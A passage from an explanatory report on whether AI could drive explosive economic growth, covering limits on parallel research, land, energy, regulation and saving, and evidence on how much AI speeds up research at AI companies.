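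Trammell therefore adds another quantity to the model, which he calls parallelization technology. It covers everything that helps people or AI systems divide research, coordinate it and combine the results. Useful research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort this technology can absorb. He thinks the number of researchers was usually the tighter limit in the past, which would explain why economists could ignore the other one. Automation could reverse this by making researchers abundant very quickly.

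Whether a software loop still accelerates depends on how fast the ceiling rises. The table illustrates Trammell's three cases with a λ of 0.6 and a β of 0.5, which give an r of 1.2. Each doubling of software also doubles the AI workforce, but research becomes harder, so maintaining the same percentage rate of progress takes 78% more useful effort.

| Rise in the ceiling per doubling of software | Time for each doubling compared with the one before | Result |
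|---|---|---|
| 100% or more | 0.93 | explosion at the usual speed |
| 90% | 0.96 | slower explosion |
| 78% | 1.00 | steady exponential growth |

In the top row, the ceiling rises at least as fast as the workforce, so it never limits useful effort, and all the doublings together take about 15 times as long as the first. In the middle row, some of the new researchers add nothing, but useful effort still grows faster than research difficulty, and all the doublings take about 26 times as long as the first. In the bottom row, useful effort grows only as fast as difficulty. Automation may then raise the growth rate, but it doesn't make growth accelerate indefinitely. If the ceiling rose more slowly still, progress would slow down.

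A software explosion on fixed chips therefore still requires an r above 1, but that is no longer enough. The figures for the ceiling are illustrative, since nobody has measured how fast the ceiling rises.

### Steps in sequence and the work of coordination

Trammell gives two reasons why a ceiling exists. One is that parts of an experiment have to happen in order. Each step in training a model starts from the result of the previous step, and researchers often need the outcome of one experiment to plan the next. Amdahl's law describes this kind of limit, and *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) calls it a hard upper bound on the speed-up from parallel work. Suppose a project would take 100 days on one machine, including 10 days of steps that must happen in order. If ten machines split the other 90 days of work, the project takes 19 days. With any number of machines it takes at least 10,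 though faster chips could shorten those 10 days.

A company also could not avoid the problem by testing every possible version of a model at once. Even if each parameter had only two possible values, a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions, far too many to store, let alone test.

Long training runs are an example of work done in sequence. A company could avoid a new run by continuing to improve a model it has already trained, or shorten the run with more efficient algorithms, but Chan and colleagues consider it unclear how much either approach can help.

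The need for coordination also limits parallel research. A million researchers are useful only if they work on different things, learn from one another's results and agree on how to combine them. Otherwise many of them will repeat discoveries that others have already made, which adds almost nothing.

AI researchers may be able to share knowledge much more easily than people do. A new copy can start with everything the existing copies know, so it doesn't need years of education or an introduction to the project. Copies can also exchange programs and complete records of experiments that all of them can read. Trammell therefore expects a large one-time rise in the ceiling on parallel research when AI takes over the work. A workforce that kept doubling could still reach the new ceiling later.

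Identical copies also tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects developers to overcome this eventually by training copies in different ways, which could make an AI team more varied than a human team of the same size.

The ceiling applies to the number of researchers, but AI could speed up research in other ways. AI researchers could become more intelligent or choose better projects, and so need fewer experiments. The ceiling also has little effect on growth from machines that build more machines, since a second factory can double production by repeating the work of the first.

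### Experiments that could measure the limits

The experiments that Ho and Whitfill call for would be most informative if AI companies randomly assigned labour and computing power to their research teams. Otherwise, better teams might receive more chips, which would make it hard to tell how much of their progress came from the chips. Cunningham and colleagues consider such a test expensive and suggest replacing some of the human researchers with AI. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

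However, the size of the change matters. The next table shows how many times faster progress becomes if researchers and computing power start with equal weight and λ is 0.6.

| σ | Twice the researchers | Ten times the researchers | Ten times both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.98 |
| 0.3 | 1.14 | 1.19 | 3.98 |
| 1 | 1.23 | 2.00 | 3.98 |
| 2.58 | 1.26 | 2.50 | 3.98 |

Doubling the number of researchers would have nearly the same effect whether σ is 1 or 2.58, and managers' guesses are unlikely to be precise enough to detect the difference. A tenfold increase would show the difference much more clearly, and companies could make such a large change far more easily with AI researchers than with people.

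Trammell proposes measuring the limit on parallel research by giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem for the same length of time. Beyond some group size, additional agents would mostly repeat one another's work. Researchers could then give the groups better coordination tools and see whether that size changes. Each group should start from the same program, because the problem gets harder as the program improves, and the added difficulty could otherwise look like a failure of coordination.

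He suggests the problem of speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. People already compete to do this, and the record of their improvements could provide further evidence. If the improvements work independently, many researchers could have found them at the same time. If each depends on earlier ones, more researchers would have helped less.

METR has measured how AI agents perform on this problem as spending rises. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Improvements made by people cost an estimated $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and returns to that spending fell much more slowly. The curve for the agents comes from a single run, and METR varied spending rather than the number of agents working at once, so the result does not show whether the agents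 ran out of ideas or failed to divide the work.

NanoGPT is also small enough to train quickly, so tests on it would provide more evidence about coordination than about delays from long experiments. To measure those delays, a company would have to repeat the test on much larger models, with chips it could otherwise use for its next product.

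## Inputs that money cannot expand quickly

AI that could do all human work would still need land, electricity and metals for its factories. Chip plants would take years to build, and governments could refuse permission. The threshold r + d > 1 includes only inputs that can be bought with output. The effect of the others depends on how important they are to production and whether other inputs can replace them.

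### A drag on growth or a ceiling on output

Davidson and colleagues tried a variant of their network model in which a fixed input such as land has an exponent of 0.1. Growth then accelerates once AI does 14% of the tasks in every sector, compared with 13% without the fixed input. The difference is small mostly because only two of the four feedback loops use land. These figures are based on reducing the exponents of capital and labour proportionally to make room for land's 0.1.

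| Sector | Weight without land | Weight with land |
|---|---|---|
| Software research | 1 | 1 |
| Chip research | 5 | 5 |
| General research | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Production | 1 | 0.84 |
| Uniform threshold | 13.3% | 13.6% |

Even if the return to chip research were 1 instead of 5, land would raise the threshold only from 28% to 30%.

Both calculations depend on σ being 1, which means that 1% more of every other input raises output by 0.9%, however scarce land becomes. If σ were 0.5, a fixed input with 10% of spending would cap output at ten times its present level, and one with 5% would cap it at twenty times. Near the cap, the loops through production and general research would lose nearly all their strength. Better software and chips could still enlarge the AI workforce, but the extra AI workers would add almost nothing to output.

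Income shares give some indication of which case applies. If σ is below 1, the fixed input takes a growing share of income as machines accumulate. At a σ of 0.5, its share would double every time output doubled. Trammell and Korinek note that the share of natural resources is below 5% and not noticeably rising, so they think a hard ceiling is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future. But this evidence comes from an economy growing by about 3% a year, in which miners and inventors had decades to respond to each shortage, and they might not keep up if growth were ten times as fast.

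Trammell and Korinek calculate that with σ at 1 and a resource exponent of 5%, output eventually grows 20 times as fast as technology. If technology improved by 1.7% a year, as it has in the United States, output would eventually grow by 34% a year. To sustain that rate while saving 20% of output and losing 5% of its capital to wear each year, an economy would need each dollar of capital to produce about $1.95 of output a year. In the figures that Erdil and Besiroglu use for the United States, a dollar of capital produces about 29 cents.

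### Land, energy and minerals

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how far the economy could expand before it ran out of land or sunlight. The last column converts their figures into years of growth at 30%, assuming no improvement in how efficiently people use either resource.

| Resource | Present use | Possible expansion | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitable land | 1.5 of 100 million km² built on | 67-fold | 16 |
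| Energy from sunlight | 0.01–0.1% of the supply | 1,000- to 10,000-fold | 26–35 |

The energy range comes from two calculations in their paper that differ by a factor of about nine. Trammell and Korinek's figure, a supply more than 5,000 times present use, lies between the two results.

Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that these limits would permit explosive growth if the move to full automation took 20 years or less. A hundredfold rise over 20 years averages only 26% a year, so about 17 years would be more accurate. Holding efficiency constant is pessimistic, but counting all habitable land as available is very generous, because farms and forests occupy most of it. If people were willing to build on only a tenth of it, land would run out after seven years of growth at 30%.

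In their debate in the magazine Asterisk, Clancy and Besiroglu disagree about how seriously to take such shortages. Besiroglu considers a shortage serious only if the resource is vital, hard to replace even with much better technology, and so scarce that a great effort could not increase its supply about tenfold. Clancy gives the example of rare-earth metals, which manufacturers use throughout the electronics industry. These metals probably fail the last condition. According to Trammell and Korinek, they occur in low concentrations throughout the Earth's crust, so with enough energy people could mine and refine more of them.

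Erdil and Besiroglu also use history to make a rough estimate of the chance of a new bottleneck. Growth has sped up by a factor of about 30 since the agricultural era, and one new bottleneck, population, appeared along the way. A simple statistical rule then gives a 40% chance that another appears before growth speeds up tenfold again. One past event is very little evidence, and they settle on a lower figure, rating it "unlikely" (10–33% on their scale) that fixed inputs will block explosive growth. They rate it "very unlikely" (1–10%) that fundamental physical limits, such as the minimum energy a computation needs, will block it. By their calculation, physics would allow enough computing on Earth for 10^17 virtual workers, more than ten million times the present population.

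### Factories, power plants and waiting

The amount of sunlight reaching the Earth does not determine how quickly anyone can build solar panels. In an appendix, Erdil and Besiroglu model an economy in which machines build machines but new investment takes effect only after a delay. Their result simplifies to

g + D × g² = G

where G is the growth rate without any delay, D is the average delay in years and g is the growth rate that remains.

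| Average delay | Growth if G is 30% | Growth if G is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 60% |
| 1 year | 24% | 42% |
| 3 years | 19% | 31% |
| 5 years | 16% | 26% |
| 10 years | 13% | 20% |

They think delays of a few years are likely but that the effect is safe to ignore beside the other uncertainties. However, their central estimate for an AI workforce was almost exactly 30%, so even a one-year delay would push it below the threshold for explosive growth. Even with a delay, growth has no ceiling if better technology keeps raising G, but it rises more slowly. Once growth is very fast, quadrupling G only about doubles g.

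Erdil and Besiroglu note that China sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached 15%, so explosive growth would require only twice the fastest pace on record, and AI would help with the building. But China could buy machines and copy methods that other countries had already developed, while an economy at the technological frontier would have to invent new machines and methods as well as build the factories.

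Delays may also lengthen as projects grow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that each tenfold increase in computing power adds to the time between starting a project and selling the product. It predicts that this will soon slow the growth of AI computing, partly because investors will want to see returns from one step before spending hundreds of billions of dollars on the next.

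In this model, a shortage of electricity or memory chips lengthens D, provided that high prices lead someone to build more power plants or memory factories. The shortage becomes a lasting limit if supply does not respond for many years, for example because a government refuses to approve new power lines. A cancelled data centre could be a sign of a temporary shortage, a lasting limit or weak demand, and its developer may build somewhere else.

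Other delays come from nature. Clancy mentions crops that need a season to grow, diseases that take years to progress and rockets that engineers must launch to learn whether the design works. Besiroglu replies that a richer society could launch a hundred designs at once instead of one a year, plan each test more carefully and replace some tests with simulations. These methods would work better for rockets than for a drug whose side effects appear after ten years, because testing a thousand versions of the drug at once would not reveal the long-term effects of any of them sooner.

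Clancy also suggests that AI may have to learn some jobs at the pace of a human apprentice, because the training data comes from doing the job. This delay would occur only once per occupation, since the developer could copy the first system that learned the job.

### Legal permission

Governments could restrict large training runs, forbid AI to work unsupervised in courts and hospitals, or use copyright law to keep data from developers. Erdil and Besiroglu think restrictions on training are feasible for now, because the largest runs need so many chips, but they doubt the restrictions would last. Besiroglu estimates that the cost of training a model to a given standard falls by about 60% a year, so a $100 million project would cost $10,000 within ten years. Enforcement would then require close surveillance of ordinary computers. Countries would also fear falling behind their rivals, so Erdil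 and Besiroglu expect regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect, more than the strict control of nuclear power.

Erdil and Besiroglu rate regulation, like fixed inputs, as "unlikely" to block explosive growth. Their historical example is England, which tried to keep its industrial technology at home by banning the export of machines and the emigration of skilled workers. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, smugglers often got both out of the country, and the government eventually repealed the bans.

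The example is about stopping technology from spreading, but many of the rules that worry Clancy govern its use, such as planning permission, environmental assessments, drug trials, aviation approval and professional licences. Cheaper training does not make these rules harder to enforce, because power stations and hospitals are easy to find. Legislators could change the rules, and Besiroglu expects the enormous gains from AI to push them to do so. Clancy answers that this assumes the conclusion, since the political pressure will be that strong only if AI has already turned out to be very powerful. Such regulation looks most like a long delay, though it could become permanent in any country whose voters preferred it. World output could still grow explosively if enough large countries chose differently.

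### The wish for human service

People still pay to watch human chess players, although computers play better. Trammell and Korinek report a conjecture that demand for human workers will persist in childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and the supervision of AI. If so, human labour would remain a fixed input even when machines could do every job.

Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how much output could rise if people insisted on human workers for some fraction of tasks, everything else became unlimited and all workers moved to the remaining jobs:

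| Tasks reserved for people | σ = 0.33 | σ = 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89-fold | 36,000-fold |
| 10% | 32-fold | 3,200-fold |
| 25% | 8-fold | 128-fold |

They think 5–10% of tasks and a σ of about 0.7 are realistic, so they rate this objection "very unlikely" to succeed. Even the eightfold rise would be explosive if it happened within eight years. But Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3 for the economy as a whole, and at that value, reserving half of all tasks for people would limit the gain to a factor of 2.7. Nobody knows what share of tasks people would reserve once they were many times richer and could afford human attention.

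The number of machines could grow explosively in any case. In an example from Trammell and Korinek, machines need no human help to build more machines, but consumer goods and services still need people. If capital has an exponent of 0.4 in the production of those goods and services, and the stock of machines grows by 30% a year, consumption grows by only 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that even if the demand for human service held back measured output, energy use, chip production and military strength could still grow explosively.

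### Many small bottlenecks

Erdil and Besiroglu complain that critics of explosive growth often cite an obstacle, such as land or regulation, without calculating how much growth it would still allow. Clancy's argument is harder to dismiss this way because he accepts that no single obstacle would be enough to prevent explosive growth. He expects "a billion little bottlenecks", with materials scarce in one industry, data in another and permits in a third. The products of industries without obstacles would become so cheap that they would hardly count in GDP. Some of the extra intelligence would also go into contests that produce nothing, such as rival advertising campaigns or patent disputes.

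The task equation gives a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose each obstacle holds a different 5% of spending at its present level and everything else becomes unlimited. With σ at 0.5, one obstacle caps output at 20 times its present level, five cap it at four times and ten cap it at twice. Ten minor obstacles together could therefore prevent explosive growth that any one of them alone would allow, at least until people removed some of them.

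Erdil and Besiroglu assess nine objections to explosive growth and judge five "unlikely" to block it and four "very unlikely". If those terms meant 20% and 5%, and the objections were independent, the chance that at least one would block explosive growth would be 73%. They argue that the objections are correlated, because very capable AI would help to overcome all of them, and this lowers the combined figure. They put the odds of explosive growth at about even.

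In the debate, Besiroglu put the probability of explosive growth at 65% if AI automates the vast majority of tasks, and later gave 25–75% as a sensible range. Clancy put it at 10–20%. They differ partly in how much they trust the models. Clancy doubts that any economic model can make strong quantitative forecasts so far outside past experience, and this doubt applies as much to calculations of bottlenecks as to those of growth.

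### Saving and the cost of getting there

Someone also has to pay for the machines. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, and Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that this would raise real interest rates. In the standard theory,

real interest rate = impatience + θ × expected growth of consumption

where θ measures how much people dislike uneven consumption over time. With impatience at 1% and θ at 1, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 30% raises the interest rate from 3% to 31%. A new chip factory would then have to earn at least 31% a year to be worth building. According to Chow and colleagues, fear that AI might cause human extinction would have the same effect, since saving is pointless for people who expect no future.

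Trammell and Korinek reply that saving cannot fall fast enough to stop the acceleration. This follows from the same equation, because a rising return on machines requires consumption, and so output, to grow ever faster. The argument fails if θ rises quickly and without limit as people get richer. It also applies only once machines can replace workers. Before then, investors might face high interest rates while machines still earned ordinary returns.

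Other motives could increase saving. In the model in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025), households have a reason to save before the technology arrives, because their share of the automated labour depends on their wealth at that point. Automation would also shift income from workers to owners of capital, who currently save more, although Trammell and Korinek cite models in which retirees own most of the capital and spend it. The net effect on saving is uncertain, and it would affect how fast the economy grows. In Erdil and Besiroglu's calculation for an AI workforce, cutting the saving rate from 20% to 10% lowers growth from 30% to 15%.

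Spending on AI could also outgrow the economy before AI does enough work to pay for it. *The tension between AI and productivity*, a working paper on the cost of generative AI, warns that if models keep growing at their current pace, the investment will be "totally unaffordable within a decade". That timescale is plausible. If AI investment starts at 1% of output and doubles every year while output grows by 3%, it reaches 20% of output, roughly what a Western country saves, in four and a half years. If the investment grows by 50% a year instead, it takes eight years.

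Investors have not yet shown much restraint. A chart by the investment company Vanguard shows AI investment rising by about 1.1% of GDP in under four years, faster than Vanguard forecast in December 2025 and more steeply than in four earlier investment booms. Growth in this spending must eventually slow to the growth rate of the economy, unless AI raises that rate first. A slowdown would not by itself weaken the feedback loops, because their strength does not depend on how much people invest. But if investors lost confidence, as they did in earlier "AI winters", before AI could do enough tasks to reach the threshold, the remaining automation could take much longer.

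## How far AI replaces human researchers today

Every threshold in the growth models depends on how much research AI does in place of people, and nobody has measured that share directly. Companies and outside researchers instead report how much code AI writes, how much time it saves on a task, how much more a researcher produces, and how much faster AI itself improves. AI can write a very large share of the code while its own improvement speeds up only a little.

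Suppose a researcher used to spend half of a 40-hour week writing code, and AI now writes 80% of the lines. Those are the easy lines, which used to take only ten hours, and instructing the AI and checking its work takes two hours. The same work now takes 32 hours, so the researcher can produce 1.25 times as much. But research also needs computing power. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, uses an estimate in which the pace of research is proportional to researchers' output to the power 0.55 multiplied by computing power to the power 0.45. With the same computing power, research goes only 1.13 times as fast.

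| Measure | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Share of code that AI writes | 80% |
| Speed-up on the tasks AI does | 5 times |
| Researcher's output | 1.25 times |
| Pace of research | 1.13 times |

### Code and agents inside the laboratories

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the most figures, nearly all from its own records. According to its *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

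Some of this code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. If Anthropic would never have spent that long on those errors, the fixes were worth less to it than four years of an engineer's time.

In September 2026, the company added an R&D Automation Index, which rates its research and development work on a scale devised by Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without any human involvement. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the work (AL4) by August, up from less than 1% in February. At that level, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI at least collaborated in more than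 90% of the work, and none of the measured areas had reached AL5.

Anthropic says Claude leads 26% of its AI R&D work. This isn't the automated share, f, because people still supervise the work. Even if we treated it as f for software research, it would add only 0.26 to the sum in the network model, where growth accelerates if the sum exceeds 1. Anthropic based the ratings behind the figure on Slack messages and other internal documents. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. Rating errors probably don't explain all of the rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, but the level is uncertain.

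In August, Anthropic's main internal platform was running about 30,000 agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step work) at any one time. That number is a poor measure of how much research they completed. According to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents at Anthropic spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person to give instructions, feedback or approval. Doubling the agents' speed would therefore shorten a session by only about 10%. The share of interactive sessions that went into setting up and supervising AI rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026.

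In a July 2026 statement quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI said the share of research computing power used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months. A company is unlikely to divert scarce chips to coding agents on that scale unless it thinks they are useful. But without the starting share, we cannot tell whether the agents now use most of the research chips or only a small part.

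### Time saved on a task

METR (2026) estimated time savings from January 2026 transcripts of seven of its own technical staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent made them about 1.5 to 13 times as fast on the tasks they did with it. METR treats these factors as a soft upper bound on the real gain, because people choose to use AI where it helps most, and doing those tasks ten times as fast doesn't mean they produce ten times as much value.

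Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It used language models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed for each contribution without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the days on which someone contributed contained more than 24 hours' worth of such work, which no engineer could have done by hand in a day. The share was 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI calls its estimate an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built less, or built something different.

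An experiment can avoid some of these problems by randomly choosing which tasks people may do with AI. METR ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20%. Coding agents have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown figure is out of date. People may still misjudge how much AI helps them, however, and this concern applies to every survey of AI's benefits.

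Repeating the experiment has become difficult. In a later round, METR (2026) paid developers $50 an hour to work on tasks they chose, with AI disallowed for half of the tasks. More developers than before said they would not accept that condition, and 30–50% of those surveyed held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The trial therefore misses some of the people and tasks that AI probably helps most, so it probably underestimates the time saved. Estimates based on records of AI use are biased in the other direction, so the true saving probably lies between the two.

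### How much more a researcher produces

AI can speed up tasks by more than it raises the value of the research, because researchers spend more time on tasks that become quick to do. For example, a researcher may use AI to build an elaborate display of results in an hour instead of a week. This appears to save a week, but a plain table would have been nearly as useful.

METR (2026) tried to separate speed from value in a survey of 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers, between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three questions about the value of their work, such as how long it would have taken to deliver equally valuable work without AI, the median multipliers were only 1.4 to 2. On one of these questions, the median was 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, with a forecast of 2.5 for March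 2027.

Even the lower figures may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to respond. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier gap between believed and measured gains, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

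Anthropic's staff gave higher estimates. In March 2026, the company polled 130 people in its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview, then its newest model, as without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain to be somewhat lower. It had used an earlier staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, but METR (2026) found that those results provided little evidence about risk because of the sample size, the wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions.

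Kwa avoids asking people for their opinion and starts from the eightfold rise in code. He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI doesn't help with anything else. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between code and other research work, is 1, a researcher's output rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. It seems that the answer should depend heavily on σ, but it hardly does:

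| σ between code and other research work | Coding speed-up needed for 8 times the code | Share of time then spent coding | Researcher's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If σ is low, researchers move their time to other work when coding gets faster. They would then write eight times as much code only if AI had made coding extremely fast, which would also have freed a lot of time. If σ is high, they spend more time coding, so a smaller speed-up would produce the same amount of code.

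The table also gives a rare indication of σ within AI research. Kwa thinks it implausible that AI makes coding more than 23 times as fast or that Anthropic's researchers spend less than 17% of their time on it, so he puts σ at 0.5 or higher. Jones and Tonetti prefer 0.3 for the whole economy. Even at 0.5, free and instant code would raise a researcher's output at most fourfold.

The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In METR's early-2025 experiment, developers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per task when allowed to use AI, with a wide margin of error. Dividing by that factor reduces the eightfold increase in code to about 4.4-fold, which lowers the estimate of researcher output to roughly twice its old level. Researchers may also write code because it has become enjoyable or easy, which would violate the assumption that they divide their time sensibly.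 Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, but he presents it as his opinion and says others at METR disagree.

### Following a goal and choosing one

AI does best at research tasks with a fixed goal and a quick test. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run faster. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program run about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original program was, so the result doesn't mean that real training became 52 times as fast.

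AI has also completed a research project with fewer instructions. Anthropic asked AI agents to work on an open problem in AI safety, which is how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant that the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and 100% meant that it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

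It is harder to test how well AI chooses the next step in research. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which the researcher had taken a detour, and asked several models to propose the next step without showing them what followed. Another copy of Claude, which was shown how the session ended, compared each proposal with the researcher's choice. It rated Mythos Preview's proposal better 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025.

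Anthropic had selected moments when the researcher's choice was poor. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. Given both results, AI would match the researchers overall only if about two-thirds of their decisions were as poor as those in the first set. The improvement between models is therefore better evidence than the 64%, which doesn't show that AI has better research judgement than people.

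Other evidence is similarly mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly relative to human ones, and another that found AI had weaknesses in both choosing ideas and carrying them out. In tests by AI companies, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, but rarely solve complex debugging problems. AI has thus taken over much of the work of carrying out research but less of the work of directing it, where bottlenecks would matter most if people kept doing it.

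### The pace of AI progress

With the exponents from the opening example, which come from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, a 2.8-fold rise in researcher output makes research about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take a rise of about 3.5-fold. Kwa uses this calculation to reconcile his estimate with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI's effect was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" of the company's overall pace of progress. Anthropic has not published the method behind that statement.

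In November 2026, METR published an outside estimate of how fast Anthropic's models were improving, based on the company's internal data. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, interviewed researchers, and concluded that the models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports that progress since October 2025 on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's wider range, which allows for other uncertainties, is 1.3 to 3.

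METR found that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research and development. If we apply that share to the extra 0.9, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast, less than a doubling. The ends of the confidence interval give a range of 1.4 to 2.4 times. Anthropic's April statement may therefore still have been true in October, or AI may have more than doubled the company's rate of progress by then.

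The effect on software alone could be larger. Davidson and Houlden assume that software and computing power each contributed half of the earlier progress. If so, and if computing power kept growing as before, software would have to improve 2.8 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.9 times as fast.

This is the most direct evidence so far, but outsiders cannot check much of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and defended the redactions as a way to avoid showing competitors how to speed up. He promised a separate analysis by Anthropic within weeks. The index also consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate how much AI's abilities have improved in general. METR thinks progress may have been unusually slow between 2023 and 2025,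 in which case part of the apparent acceleration is a return to normal.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

A faster pace doesn't by itself mean that AI could keep accelerating without more people or chips. To test that, Cunningham and colleagues divide the software loop into three links and multiply their strengths:

loop strength = r × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to algorithms)

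Acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. The earlier condition for a fixed stock of chips, r > 1, assumed that doubling software quality doubled research effort. In this version, the effect of software quality on research effort has to be measured.

One shortcut for estimating r is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff of leading AI companies and the supply of chips, which gives an r of about ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

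For the third link, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Models trained with twice as much computing power score about 4.5 points higher, or 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of computing power. They assume that doubling an algorithm's efficiency has the same effect as doubling computing power. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that gains from algorithms depend on scale makes this doubtful, because better algorithms may achieve less when the chips stay fixed.

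With these values, the middle link must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15 per point, so a model that scores one point higher would have to raise research effort by about 15%. At exactly 1/6.5, doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, which doubles research effort and eventually doubles efficiency again.

No study has measured the middle link, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly found any gain from AI. Spreading the fourfold gain over 16 points gives

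ln 4 / 16 = 0.09

The loop strength is then 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.56. Doubling efficiency would raise research effort by 48% and then raise efficiency by a further 48%, so each round would be weaker than the last. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, AI would have had to raise research effort almost twelvefold.

The fourfold figure is generous because people tend to overstate such gains, and because it describes only staff output, while research effort also includes computing power for experiments. With Greenblatt's exponents, quadrupling staff output multiplies research effort by only 2.1. The figures are also slightly mismatched, since the poll was about Mythos Preview and the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

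A different value of r could raise or lower the result. The table shows the loop strength for other estimates of algorithmic progress that Cunningham and colleagues cite, with research effort still growing threefold a year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r | Loop strength if research effort doubled | Loop strength if it quadrupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (initial training, small models) | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
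| 2.5 times (initial training, largest models) | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| 3 times (their choice) | 1.0 | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 10 times (all stages of development) | 2.1 | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Only the combination of the fastest algorithmic progress and the full fourfold gain passes the threshold. But the same shortcut overstated r almost threefold for the chess engine Stockfish, so the true r could be far from any of these values. The loop was more likely than not below the threshold, but the data are too rough to be sure.

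The figure of 0.09 per point is also an average over the whole period, and the latest models may contribute more per point than earlier ones. If AI doubled research effort over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last four, the average would still be 0.09, but the last four points would have added 0.17 each, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response has been rising, and the figures for code also suggest this. According to Kwa, code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. The response could fall again once AI writes nearly all the code, unless AI also takes over choosing experiments.

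METR's finding that the pace of progress had nearly doubled doesn't show whether the feedback loop is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating, because a loop below that threshold can also double the pace. If the number of researchers and their computing power keep growing at the same rates, a loop of strength 0.5 eventually makes software improve 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 times as fast as it would without feedback. Software would then keep improving at that faster rate instead of accelerating further.

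Cunningham and colleagues call for a randomised trial to measure how much extra AI capability adds to productivity. A company could give some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, then compare their progress with equal computing power. This would measure this effect for the latest models instead of averaging over 16 points. The trial might also be easier to run than METR's, since developers who refuse to work without AI may be willing to use a slightly older model.
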